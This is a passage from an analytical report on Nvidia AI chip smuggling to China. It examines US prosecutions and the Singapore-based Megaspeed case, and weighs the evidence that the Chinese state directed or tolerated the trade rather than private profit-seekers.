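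Huawei's factories therefore easily meet the test for state encouragement, at least on funding. Proving state direction would require something like the VPK's lists, such as a document in which a ministry told Huawei or Sophgo to get a certain number of TSMC dies and set aside funds for them.

### How long proof took

Directorate T had existed for 11 years before Vetrov's documents gave Western governments proof of what it did. The public learned the outline in May 1982, when Congress received a report on the Soviet programme. The detailed figures came out only in September 1985, as The New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms* (1985) reported. The Toshiba deal, a single purchase involving several companies, took about six years to become public.

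The US chip controls are just over four years old. If Beijing had begun directing smugglers as soon as they took effect, proof would appear in 2028 after a delay like Toshiba's, or in 2037 after one like that of the Pentagon's detailed report. The lack of a published order is therefore still weak evidence that Beijing isn't directing them. That evidence should get stronger if more time passes and no order appears, particularly if investigators get access to the people who financed the largest deals.

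Weiss complained that his colleagues treated a lack of evidence as proof that there was no plan. People remember the case because he was right about the Soviet Union. Analysts who suspected a plan where none existed could have made the same complaint, and no defector would have arrived to settle the matter.

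## What the smuggling prosecutions show about money and motive

American criminal cases provide the best public record of who pays for smuggled chips, because federal agents can obtain bank transfer records, warehouse paperwork and phone messages that reporters rarely see. Apart from the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations, the main cases involve a shell company near Houston, a fake property firm in Florida, three men who ordered servers in the name of Thai companies, and a computer dealer near Los Angeles. In the Houston case, which has the fullest record, the money and instructions came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, and prosecutors have not alleged that a state body was behind those companies.

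### The Houston network

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the pleas that December as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

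Hsu needed little money of his own. The US attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China and bought at least $60 million of chips, so the transfers could have paid for most of its purchases. Ganjei said agents had stopped about $100 million more in chips. The announcement doesn't include how much money Hsu kept.

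The Wire China, a news site about Chinese business, used the plea agreement and other court papers to trace two of the orders. Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo and lied about where they were going. Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part. The first order was a $10.8 million purchase of 60 circuit boards that hold up to eight H100s each. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen that the papers don't name.

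The second buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. The Wire China found evidence that a mainland company, Shengda, controls Fortune Global. Shengda is based in Shenzhen and specialises in data centre logistics.

BIS agents detained the first part of that order in Atlanta in February. Hsu then began sending chips through warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's name with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently a fake company. Prosecutors say Fanyue Gong hired the workers. Gong owned a small New York firm that provided computer services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses.

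The relabelling seems to have relied on casual labour. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, reports that one worker said Gong paid him in cash or by cheque and lent him a car to reach the warehouses. The worker got the addresses from a group chat of 20 to 30 people, some of whom had Chinese phone numbers.

In May 2025 agents removed a batch of chips from a New Jersey warehouse, and the smugglers thought someone had stolen them. A person connected to Fortune Global offered an undercover agent $1 million for the chips' return, but wanted them inspected first. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia data-centre company Asiacom Americas, organised the inspection team. After the inspection, an associate wired the $1 million to an account controlled by the US government.

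Fortune Global's side evidently considered the chips its own and was willing to pay to recover them, as a private buyer would be. A ministry could have promised to reimburse it, but nothing in the record suggests this. An intelligence service protecting the network would also have wanted to warn it that US agents had the chips. The MSS may not have known they did, so the episode is only modest evidence against state protection.

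Fox, another BIS agent, swore in the complaint against Yuan (*Criminal Complaint*, 2025) that an employee of the Shenzhen company told Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not say the chips were going to China. Fox also swore that a second person from that company told one of Yuan's employees to replace the Nvidia labels. If this is right, the customer was directing the smuggling.

The complaint calls the Hong Kong company the "ultimate customer" for some of the chips. But a logistics company has little use for thousands of AI chips, so it was probably buying for someone else, who could have been an AI developer, a cloud company or a public laboratory. The clients of Asiacom's parent company in Beijing include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, but that doesn't show that any of them wanted these chips. KEDT reported that prosecutors did not speculate about whether a foreign government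 was involved.

Hsu's sentencing was due in February 2026. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. In June a Houston judge delayed the trial in an Nvidia smuggling case that appears to be theirs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

### Florida, Georgia and California

The Florida case is much smaller. In November 2025 federal agents arrested four men over Nvidia chips that allegedly went from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that prosecutors accused two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, of setting up a property company in Tampa as a front. The scheme allegedly delivered 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

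Chinese firms wired the front company about $4 million, according to FDD. If all of that money paid for the 400 A100s, each chip cost $10,000, roughly the usual price in 2023, so the transfers don't show how much the men earned. A Tampa man has since pleaded guilty to export violations in the case, Axelbank (2026) reported on 8 December in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*.

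Fortune (2025) quotes the Florida indictment as alleging that the Chinese military sought the chips for "weapons design and testing". This gives the military a reason to want such chips, but it doesn't establish that the military ordered or paid for these ones. Prosecutors also have reason to mention military uses in any chip case, because those uses are part of the official justification for the controls.

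In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle servers to China through Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million from a Californian company in October 2023, claiming to act for a Thai firm. Of these servers, 600 contained controlled chips. The order fell through after the chipmaker failed to verify the Thai customer. English tried to order another 500 servers in April 2024, but that deal also failed.

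English had paid the Californian company more than $20 million towards the first order, but the announcement doesn't explain where he got the money or whether he recovered it. That is a lot to pay with no obvious security, so whoever provided the money would be an important witness. It could have come from a Chinese AI company, a speculator or a state-backed fund. Gerut reported in May that Zheng was in custody without bail and that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

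In the largest of these cases, Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, was arrested on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. In one deal, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

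This is the only one of the cases in which a US official has publicly named the Chinese government as the customer. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said the bureau's investigation found that Lui allegedly "sold the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology.

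Rozhavsky may have been speaking loosely. In the Georgia case, he accused the defendants of conspiring to sell to "buyers in China" but also spoke of people who profit by "supplying hostile nation states". The Justice Department's summary of the evidence in that case describes no state buyer. But Rozhavsky works in counterintelligence and may know who received Lui's servers. If he is right, Lui's case is good evidence that the state buys smuggled chips on a large scale, though not that a state body told Lui to smuggle them.

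### Whether the cases are connected

The table compares what prosecutors have alleged or defendants have admitted. "Not stated" refers to the published accounts of each case.

| | Houston | Florida | Georgia | EarthMade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who placed the orders | Hsu, through Hao Global | A front company in Tampa | English, in the name of two Thai companies | Lui, through EarthMade |
| Source of the money | Over $50m from China | About $4m from Chinese firms | Over $20m paid by English, origin not stated | Over $176m from two Malaysian shipping companies |
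| Described buyer | An unnamed Shenzhen company, and Fortune Global | Recipients in China | Customers in China | A buyer in China |
| Defendants' earnings | Not stated | Not stated | Both orders failed | Not stated |
| Alleged state role | None | The military sought the chips | None | An FBI official says the government was the customer |
| Latest reported status | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty | One guilty plea reported in December 2026 | Charged in March 2026 | Indicted in September 2026 |

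No financier, freight company or buyer appears by name in more than one column. That is some evidence that these were separate businesses, but the published accounts leave many of the companies unnamed. For example, the two Malaysian firms that paid EarthMade could also have worked for the Florida group. The Justice Department's counterintelligence and export control section helped prosecute both the Houston and Georgia cases, so its lawyers could have noticed an overlap between those two, though they would not necessarily have announced it.

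The schemes resemble one another in where the money came from. Logistics or shipping companies supplied money in both the Houston and EarthMade cases, although such companies don't normally pay for the goods they move. In the case against ALX Solutions, the Department of Justice alleges that the declared recipients in Singapore and Malaysia never paid for the goods. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024.

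The resemblance is only weak evidence of a common organiser, because a freight company already handles the goods and is an obvious choice for anyone hiding a Chinese buyer.

The evidence of coordination is much better inside the Houston network. The same US logistics company handled chips that Hsu had bought and chips that Gong's workers relabelled. A second vendor, in Massachusetts, which prosecutors have not charged, twice sent pallets of Nvidia chips to the New Jersey warehouse. Fox also dates the Hong Kong company's part in the conspiracy to November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first purchase.

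Fortune Global and Shengda thus seem to have used several suppliers, who may have known little about one another. A large commercial buyer might do this to depend less on any single dealer, but the arrangement would look much the same if Shengda were working for a ministry. To tell the difference, investigators would need to find out who was paying Shengda.

Erich Grunewald, the smuggling researcher, told The Wire China that many people smuggle opportunistically. They may already run a legitimate trading company and notice how much they could earn reselling AI chips. Gong's computer-services firm and Lui's dealership fit that description reasonably well. Hao Global was a shell company, so it doesn't, but its owner could still have been an opportunist who found a Chinese customer.

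### What the participants wanted and feared

The messages in the Georgia case are the most direct evidence of motive. Kelly, a marketing executive, allegedly created a group chat called "GPU Partnership" in 2023. That June he told English that the seller needed more details about English's company and customers. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier, adding "not breaking my back". In July Zheng posted a message about what the chips were worth in China.

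By March 2024 Kelly was looking for more partners. He sent Zheng a draft message describing "a lucrative business right now", with millions of dollars in profit per order. In it, he invited people to find customers who needed chips or to act as a "pass through partner" for customers in China. Zheng, worried about attracting the US government's attention, answered 28 minutes later: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng reassured him that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

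If these messages are genuine, the three men were trying to build a business, which is strong evidence that they acted for profit. Brokers with a guaranteed state customer would have less need to advertise for others, and an intelligence officer supervising them would probably have objected to a recruitment message that mentioned China. One of the customers Kelly said they already had could still have been a state body, because the messages don't identify them.

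The Houston participants also gave commercial reasons for what they did. When Asiacom's Beijing office helped recover the missing chips, one of its employees explained in a group chat that Fortune Global was a "best friend" of the company. Shengda was one of Asiacom's main suppliers as recently as 2022, so Asiacom had a business relationship to protect. The chat included two senior Asiacom employees in Beijing and three representatives of Fortune Global and Shengda, and nobody mentions a government body in The Wire China's account.

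They mostly feared getting caught by Americans. Yuan allegedly told an employee not to put false labels on one batch of chips because he thought doing so would look suspicious. He and the Chinese companies also allegedly prepared a false story to persuade BIS to release the detained goods. The worker who relabelled chips for Gong said nobody had told him the purpose, but he suspected "it was not a good thing". He had learned from videos on Chinese platforms that such chips could not legally go to China.

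None of the quoted messages refers to a ministry, a quota or an official who might help if something went wrong. Participants with official connections might well have boasted about them to reassure nervous partners. But prosecutors select messages that prove the defendants knew where the chips were going, and they could leave out a remark about a Chinese official, particularly if the FBI was still investigating him. And if Alex Joske is right that the MSS may not tell people whom they work for, a broker could have failed to mention a state client because he didn't know he had one.

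### What a criminal case can leave out

Prosecutors can convict a smuggler without showing who wanted the chips, and they have to show even less in the early filings, which only have to justify an arrest. Fox states in his affidavit that it "does not set forth all my knowledge" of the matter.

American law also helps prosecutors keep intelligence out of court. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can allow them to give the defence a summary in place of secret documents. If an intercepted call linked Shengda to the MSS, prosecutors might leave it out, because they could convict Yuan without revealing how the government had obtained the call.

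Still, prosecutors do sometimes mention a state customer. In 2025 they charged Cui Guanghai, who is Chinese, and John Miller, who is British, with trying to buy missiles, air defence radar and other military equipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the two men said the goods were for a "local government" in China, which would have them reverse-engineered. The client would allegedly pay two or three times what the equipment cost. Brokers can invent an important client to impress a seller, but the case shows that prosecutors don't automatically leave such claims out of an indictment.

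In another example, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, admitted in its 2025 plea agreement that employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university. US officials believe the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for military and nuclear simulations. The lack of a similar claim in the Houston and Georgia cases is therefore slight evidence that investigators had not found a state buyer, or at least not one they could name publicly.

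The smugglers who get caught may also be unrepresentative. All of the defendants here used American suppliers, and most lived in the United States, where the FBI could arrest them. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that he found the Houston scheme striking because many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, where law enforcement is less active. A Chinese ministry would have good reason to smuggle through those countries rather than Texas. It could also give its brokers better false identities and warn them about investigations, so state-directed networks would probably be underrepresented among the prosecutions.

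The cases cover only a small part of the trade. Even if all the money from the alleged EarthMade sales, Hsu's $60 million of purchases and the $4 million in Florida was spent on chips that reached China, the total would be about $364 million. That is roughly 3 per cent of $12 billion, which is what the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate would have cost at the Super Micro price. So even if prosecutors have described these defendants accurately, there could still be a large state operation outside these cases.

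The prosecutions also mostly concern conduct from before 2025. The Georgia orders and the alleged EarthMade shipments date from 2023 and 2024, and the Houston and Florida deliveries began in October 2024. The MSS working group may have formed as late as November 2024. If so, it could not have started any of these schemes, though it could have helped some of them later. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years. If the group became active in 2025 or 2026, charges against any brokers it helped might not appear until near the end of the decade.

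## Megaspeed: the most examined case

US prosecutors, Singapore's police, intelligence officials and reporters with access to company papers have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. No other alleged smuggling route has as much public evidence about both its business and its ties to the Chinese state. The business evidence mostly points to private financiers serving Chinese technology companies, though intelligence suggests that China's security ministry knew some of the people involved, and perhaps used them.

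### From computer games to Nvidia servers

Megaspeed registered in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of the Chinese game developer 7Road, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In March 2023, 7Road transferred all its shares in the subsidiary to a company controlled by Alice Huang, who worked for a Shanghai investment firm. Huang became managing director of 7Road International, which took the name Megaspeed.

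Bao Zhiming, a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. He obtained hundreds of documents from Megaspeed and its partners and interviewed people connected to the company. China Digital Times hosts a copy of his investigation, *【404文库】财新｜康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026). Insiders told him that the plan from the start was to serve Chinese demand that US controls had pushed abroad.

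Under Megaspeed's business model, a Chinese cloud company first agreed with Nvidia on the type, number and price of the servers it wanted. It then signed a lease with Megaspeed that guaranteed a minimum payment. Megaspeed bought the servers from Nvidia, installed them in a data centre and ran them for the customer. The customer was renting computing power abroad, which was mostly lawful before November 2026, so the business could work without smuggling.

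Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as one of its cloud partners on 14 November 2023. An early business plan compared the company to CoreWeave, a large American firm that rents out Nvidia chips. Megaspeed said it had secured nearly 3,000 servers, half of Nvidia's Asia-Pacific allocation for the last quarter of 2023. It can't have paid for that many at the time. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *Megaspeed's megafast money*, a Newsweek newsletter, put its total assets for 2023 at $32.9 million, enough for about 80 servers. The claim was probably about future deliveries, or was just a sales pitch.

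Megaspeed first received large sums in 2024, when Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, paid it more than $2 billion in advance for about 5,000 servers. That works out to at least $400,000 per server. Megaspeed's assets rose to $2.98 billion that year, from $75 in 2022. Its revenue was $294 million, a little below the $320 million in its business plan.

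C4ADS traced $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed for 2022 to 2025. The company had so little money before 2024 that it must have bought nearly all of this hardware in 2024 and 2025. Apex's orders alone could account for most of it. Bao lists eight batches of computing power that Apex had ordered by mid-2025, measured in petaflops (thousands of trillions of calculations a second). A server with eight H100s or H200s delivers about 7.912 petaflops, and each of the first six batches equals a whole number of these servers. The six batches add up to 9,638 servers, which would have cost about $3.9 billion at $400,000 each.

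The last two batches were much larger, equal to about 190,000 H100s, and were due around the end of 2025, when Megaspeed was already under investigation. The order for rented capacity shows that Megaspeed had a large private customer with a business use for the chips, so its growth can be explained without a hidden state buyer. The order doesn't prove that the servers stayed in the data centre.

### Who ran the company

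Accounts of Alice Huang's time in charge differ by about two years. Tatlow and Feng write that she was a director for eight months, from March to November 2023. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, states that she led the company until 2025. Bao writes that she was chief executive when Singapore police questioned her in 2025, but also reports that she formally left management in 2023.

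Huang most likely gave up her title but kept working there. In November 2023 the shares went to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company with S$50,000 of registered capital. Its sole shareholder and director was Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Insiders told Bao that Tan only signed documents, while Huang still handled staff, administration and contact with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

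The insiders said the real boss was Kang Wei, a 51-year-old financier who founded Huang's employer, Hexi Investment, in 2010. Bao found no company in the group that listed Kang as a director or legal representative. A source said that Kang signed nothing, but that everyone at the company knew he was in charge. A former employee described Megaspeed as a husband-and-wife business. Huang therefore seems to have been a director for eight months, an influential manager until 2025, and Kang's subordinate or partner throughout.

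Megaspeed changed owners in the month when the US licence rule for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies took effect. A Singaporean owner would have made Megaspeed look exempt, though no public document gives this as the reason for the change. If the US government concluded that Kang's Chinese companies really controlled Megaspeed, it could argue that Nvidia's sales needed a licence even if every server stayed in Southeast Asia.

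Kang had a long record in finance before he went into chips. *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes how Hexi expanded from trading shares to buying control of listed companies, merging game businesses, building data centres and finally selling computing power overseas. The same investors appeared in many of these deals. 7Road was one of the companies involved, so Kang and Huang got Megaspeed from a business partner they already knew.

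CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* reports that the company's unusual footprint has led people to ask whether it is a front for the Chinese government. Empty offices are a reasonable cause for suspicion, but Bao's sources say that most of the people who ran Megaspeed worked in China and had contracts with companies that Kang controlled, which could also explain why the offices were empty.

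### The inspections and the Singapore cases

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department. In early 2025 Singapore's police started arresting people suspected of lying about the destination of Nvidia servers that passed through the city. The police charged three executives of Aperia Group, a local data company, with fraud and money laundering.

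They also charged two Chinese citizens: Li Ming, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, and Shi Bingzhe, a director of another Singapore company. The charges against the two include fraudulent trading, money laundering and computer misuse. According to Bao's sources, Li ran Megaspeed's logistics as an outside partner, the Aperia executives did a lot of business with Megaspeed, and Shi had ties to one of its shareholders.

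If these sources are right, the Singapore cases bring the fraud allegations close to Megaspeed. Li's case is the closest because he would have known where the servers went. But the charges concern deceiving suppliers and handling the proceeds, not spying or a state customer, and a private smuggler would commit the same offences as a state agent.

Police questioned Huang and stopped her from leaving Singapore. In February 2026 the authorities decided not to prosecute her, returned her passport and banned her from coming back. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November that there was too little evidence to show she was involved in any false declarations by Megaspeed. The statement helps her on the fraud allegation but has almost no bearing on the spying one, because the ministry also said it had not investigated her for espionage.

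Megaspeed has relied heavily on inspections to defend itself. In a statement dated 23 December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites repeatedly over six months and found "no evidence of any violations". China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes Nvidia as saying in November 2026 that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

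Nvidia's own conduct makes this less reassuring. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list, and that Jensen Huang told senators in December it did so because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. Inspectors can't confirm that an unopened box contains a working server.

Even a perfect inspection of Megaspeed's data centres would have accounted only for servers that Megaspeed had bought in its own name, but the latest US charges partly concern servers that someone else allegedly bought for it.

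### The charges of March and December 2026

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the first indictment, which charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun and doesn't mention Megaspeed. Liaw co-founded an American server manufacturer, which news reports identify as Super Micro, and was a senior executive and board member. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

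Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and a shipping company repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks in April and May 2025.

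When the manufacturer's compliance team came to check, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas, some of which they reused for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers from one box to another.

On this account, the sellers organised the scheme. They told the buyer what to order, and brokers passed on the servers' destinations in China. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the motive was "to drive sales and generate revenues". The release doesn't identify the Chinese customers, so they could include a state body, but nothing in it suggests that one was directing Liaw.

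Company-1 is probably not Megaspeed. Super Micro says it blocked business with Megaspeed from February 2025, but it was auditing servers sold to Company-1 that August. If they are different companies, the $2.5 billion is separate from the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed imported, and only some of the $2.5 billion may be connected to Megaspeed.

The US government first acted publicly against Megaspeed itself in November 2026, when it added the company to the Entity List along with other Southeast Asian firms. One of them, Apex, has ties to Alibaba, according to Caixin's *美国将Megaspeed等东南亚公司加入出口管制黑名单 其中一家与阿里关联* (2026). Alibaba responded that Apex had never transferred any advanced chips subject to US export controls and that it would defend its interests through legal channels. The listing shows that Washington no longer considered the earlier inspections conclusive, but BIS doesn't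 need to prove its case in court to list a company.

On 8 December prosecutors released a new version of the March indictment, which adds Shuwei Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese businessman. It alleges that the conspirators diverted servers to China partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly financed the purchases, coordinated the shipments to China and used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for.

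One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department. The indictment describes his electronics company as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said some of Megaspeed's customers had "ties to the Chinese military".

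Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three conspiracy charges: violating export controls, smuggling and defrauding the United States. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the other two are fugitives. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that it does "legitimate and lawful business". Super Micro, also uncharged, blames "three rogue individuals". Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. It has also delayed a quarterly filing while it looks into possible export violations, a more cautious position than calling the claims debunked.

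Reuters reports that a source identified the indictment's "Owner-1" as Alice Huang. Shao and Liaw mentioned her in messages about diverting servers, and when Liaw asked for a picture of "the beautiful boss", Shao sent him a photograph that included her. The messages suggest that both men knew who she was and associated her with the business, but they don't show that she, or anyone behind her, was directing them.

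If the new indictment is correct, the two largest alleged schemes shared some organisers. That would make them easier for a ministry to direct, but a private financier with good contacts at a manufacturer would probably also take on several large customers.

The public accounts don't explain where Shao got the money. He could have used customers' deposits, his own profits or a bank loan. Money from a military buyer or a state fund would be much stronger evidence of state involvement than his missile business is, since a company can make radar parts for the armed forces and sell Nvidia servers as a separate business. Even so, Shao probably knows more officials than someone like Fanyue Gong in the Houston case.

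### Contact, investment, control and tasking

Megaspeed reportedly has several kinds of ties to the Chinese state, and people often present evidence of one kind as proof of another.

| Kind of tie | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | US intelligence sources say several executives dealt directly with the MSS | What they discussed, and when it began |
| Investment | About $3.6 billion of government money passed through associated companies | Proof that it paid for Megaspeed's servers |
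| Control | None has been made public | A state body that chose managers or could stop a purchase |
| Tasking | US officials allege that the MSS worked with Huang to spy on Jensen Huang | An instruction to obtain or divert chips |

The most important new evidence is a New York Times report of 8 December, covered by Oreskovic and by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China’s spy agency*. Citing US intelligence sources, it said that multiple Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with the MSS. Earlier suspicion had centred on Huang, who might have been a special case because of her access to Nvidia's chief executive. Contact with several executives would suggest that the MSS was interested in the company as well as in her.

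US agencies were watching Huang as part of the chip investigation, so their sources may have good evidence, such as intercepted messages. But "contact" could mean a monthly meeting with a handler or a single request for information. The MSS would want to talk to anyone buying billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware, and a Chinese manager would find it hard to refuse. So some contact is likely even if Kang built the business purely for profit.

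If the contact was regular and Megaspeed was diverting servers, MSS officers probably knew about the diversion and let it continue. Such toleration would be the weakest form of state encouragement. Helping with the smuggling, as the ministry's chip working group reportedly does for other companies, would be a stronger form. The published accounts don't establish that the officers did either.

The spying allegation is separate from the question of whether Alice Huang's company smuggled chips. Her closeness to Jensen Huang gave her access to one of the best-informed people in the industry, so the MSS had reason to approach her either way. Jensen Huang has told Congress that he gave her no confidential information. President Trump has said that the Justice Department found no evidence that she was a spy, and China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears.

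Even if the MSS told her what to find out about Nvidia, that would not show that it told Megaspeed what to buy. Tatlow and Feng suggest that she may have obtained processors for customers in China while also informing for the state. That would make sense for both sides, since she would keep the business and the ministry would get intelligence without paying for thousands of servers.

The evidence of state investment in Megaspeed is weaker than the $3.6 billion figure suggests, because money that passed through associated companies may never have reached it. Ganguly (2026), in the TIME article *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, found corporate records connecting the company to "historical" Chinese state investment through a complex network of firms. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

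Government funds invest widely in Chinese technology and data centres, so a financier like Kang could easily have partners who had taken public money for other projects. Megaspeed also had a known source of funds in Apex, whose advance payment equalled about two-thirds of Megaspeed's assets in 2024. State investment isn't needed to explain how the company could afford its servers.

The link through Alibaba is less direct. According to *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times reported that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which had co-founded an AI laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called the report groundless. Even if Alibaba co-founded the laboratory, that wouldn't show that the laboratory used Megaspeed's chips, let alone that the military had asked Megaspeed to get them.

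Most of the evidence is against state control of Megaspeed. Officials have reportedly found no evidence that the MSS created the company, and its creation has an ordinary explanation in the company's history. The ministry could have taken control later, but the people who described the company's inner workings to Bao named Kang as the boss. They may not have known about a ministry handler, or may have thought it unwise to mention one to a Chinese reporter.

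### The argument that Huang was a commercial fixer

In *Alice Huang: The Spy Narrative Misses Her Real Business* (2026), the Chinese-born businessman Desmond Shum argues that Huang was a commercial fixer. He calls her a "white glove", a Chinese expression for someone who fronts for others. In his view, her job was to hold assets and maintain relationships for people who didn't want their names on them, and her access to Nvidia's chief executive was valuable because it helped the business get chips.

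Bao found that Huang held the shares for eight months before they went to Tan's company, while Kang, who seems to have made the decisions, did not appear in the paperwork. The main customer was a large Chinese technology company that wanted computing power outside China.

But a white glove can front for an official as easily as for a financier, and a fixer can also be an informant. Shum's argument therefore makes it less likely that Huang was a trained intelligence officer, but it doesn't rule out that the state had an interest in the company. To settle that, investigators would have to find out who she was fronting for and who received the profits.

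Kang's arrest is better evidence against state direction. Chinese police have reportedly detained him, and Bao writes that he is in custody over a different matter. CTB reproduces a headline reporting a rumour that he was arrested for suspected share manipulation. If Kang had been running a major supply line for the MSS, the ministry would probably have tried to protect him, or at least to keep him free to continue working.

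Kang's arrest isn't conclusive. The police and the MSS are separate bodies, and a powerful enemy elsewhere in the state might have wanted him in prison. The ministry may also have lost interest in him after Megaspeed attracted so much foreign attention. Still, the arrest is easier to explain if he was a private financier whose other deals had gone wrong.

Kang and Huang also lost control of the company. Several people told Bao that Huang lost control after a fight over company seals, the official stamps that Chinese businesses use to approve contracts. They said she had returned to Hexi's office in Shanghai and was brokering share deals. Tatlow and Feng think she is probably in China under strict state monitoring. Both accounts could be true, but a ministry that depended on Megaspeed would be unlikely to let control pass to whoever could seize the seals, unless it had chosen the new controllers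 itself.

Tatlow and Feng raise another objection to the spy story. Megaspeed's assets grew from $75 to nearly $3 billion in two years, and growth that fast attracts questions. If an intelligence service was behind the company, they say, this was "really bad tradecraft". A person in the chip industry told them that the Israelis "would never do it so badly".

This is a fair point about whether the MSS founded Megaspeed as a cover company. It is weaker as a general argument for private profit, because a private smuggler would also want to avoid attention. It also does not rule out that the MSS began using the company after it had grown. The size of the advance from Apex explains the conspicuous growth better than either good or bad spycraft.

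They also ask why Megaspeed would pass chips to China while the Chinese government was holding up hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong. The timing largely explains this, because most of the alleged diversion took place in 2024 and the first half of 2025, before Beijing limited imports of the H20 and well before the H200s piled up. Beijing had little reason to object then.

The strongest case for hidden state money rests on the company's accounts. A former employee told Bao that huge sums arrived, stayed briefly and then moved on to various accounts, and that staff sometimes signed contracts afterwards to make the transfers look like payments for real business. Another source said that by 2026 no auditor in Singapore would take Megaspeed on. Private owners hiding profits or smuggling payments would behave like this, but so might someone passing on money from a state fund, and the bank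 records could show which explanation is right.

### How far the evidence favours state encouragement

The evidence in this case favours state encouragement over both alternatives, but only moderately over purely commercial evasion. The reported MSS contacts, the public money around the founders and Shao's defence business are perhaps twice as likely if officials helped or knowingly tolerated the network as if they had no part in it. That estimate depends mostly on the contacts, and the reports of them rely on unnamed sources.

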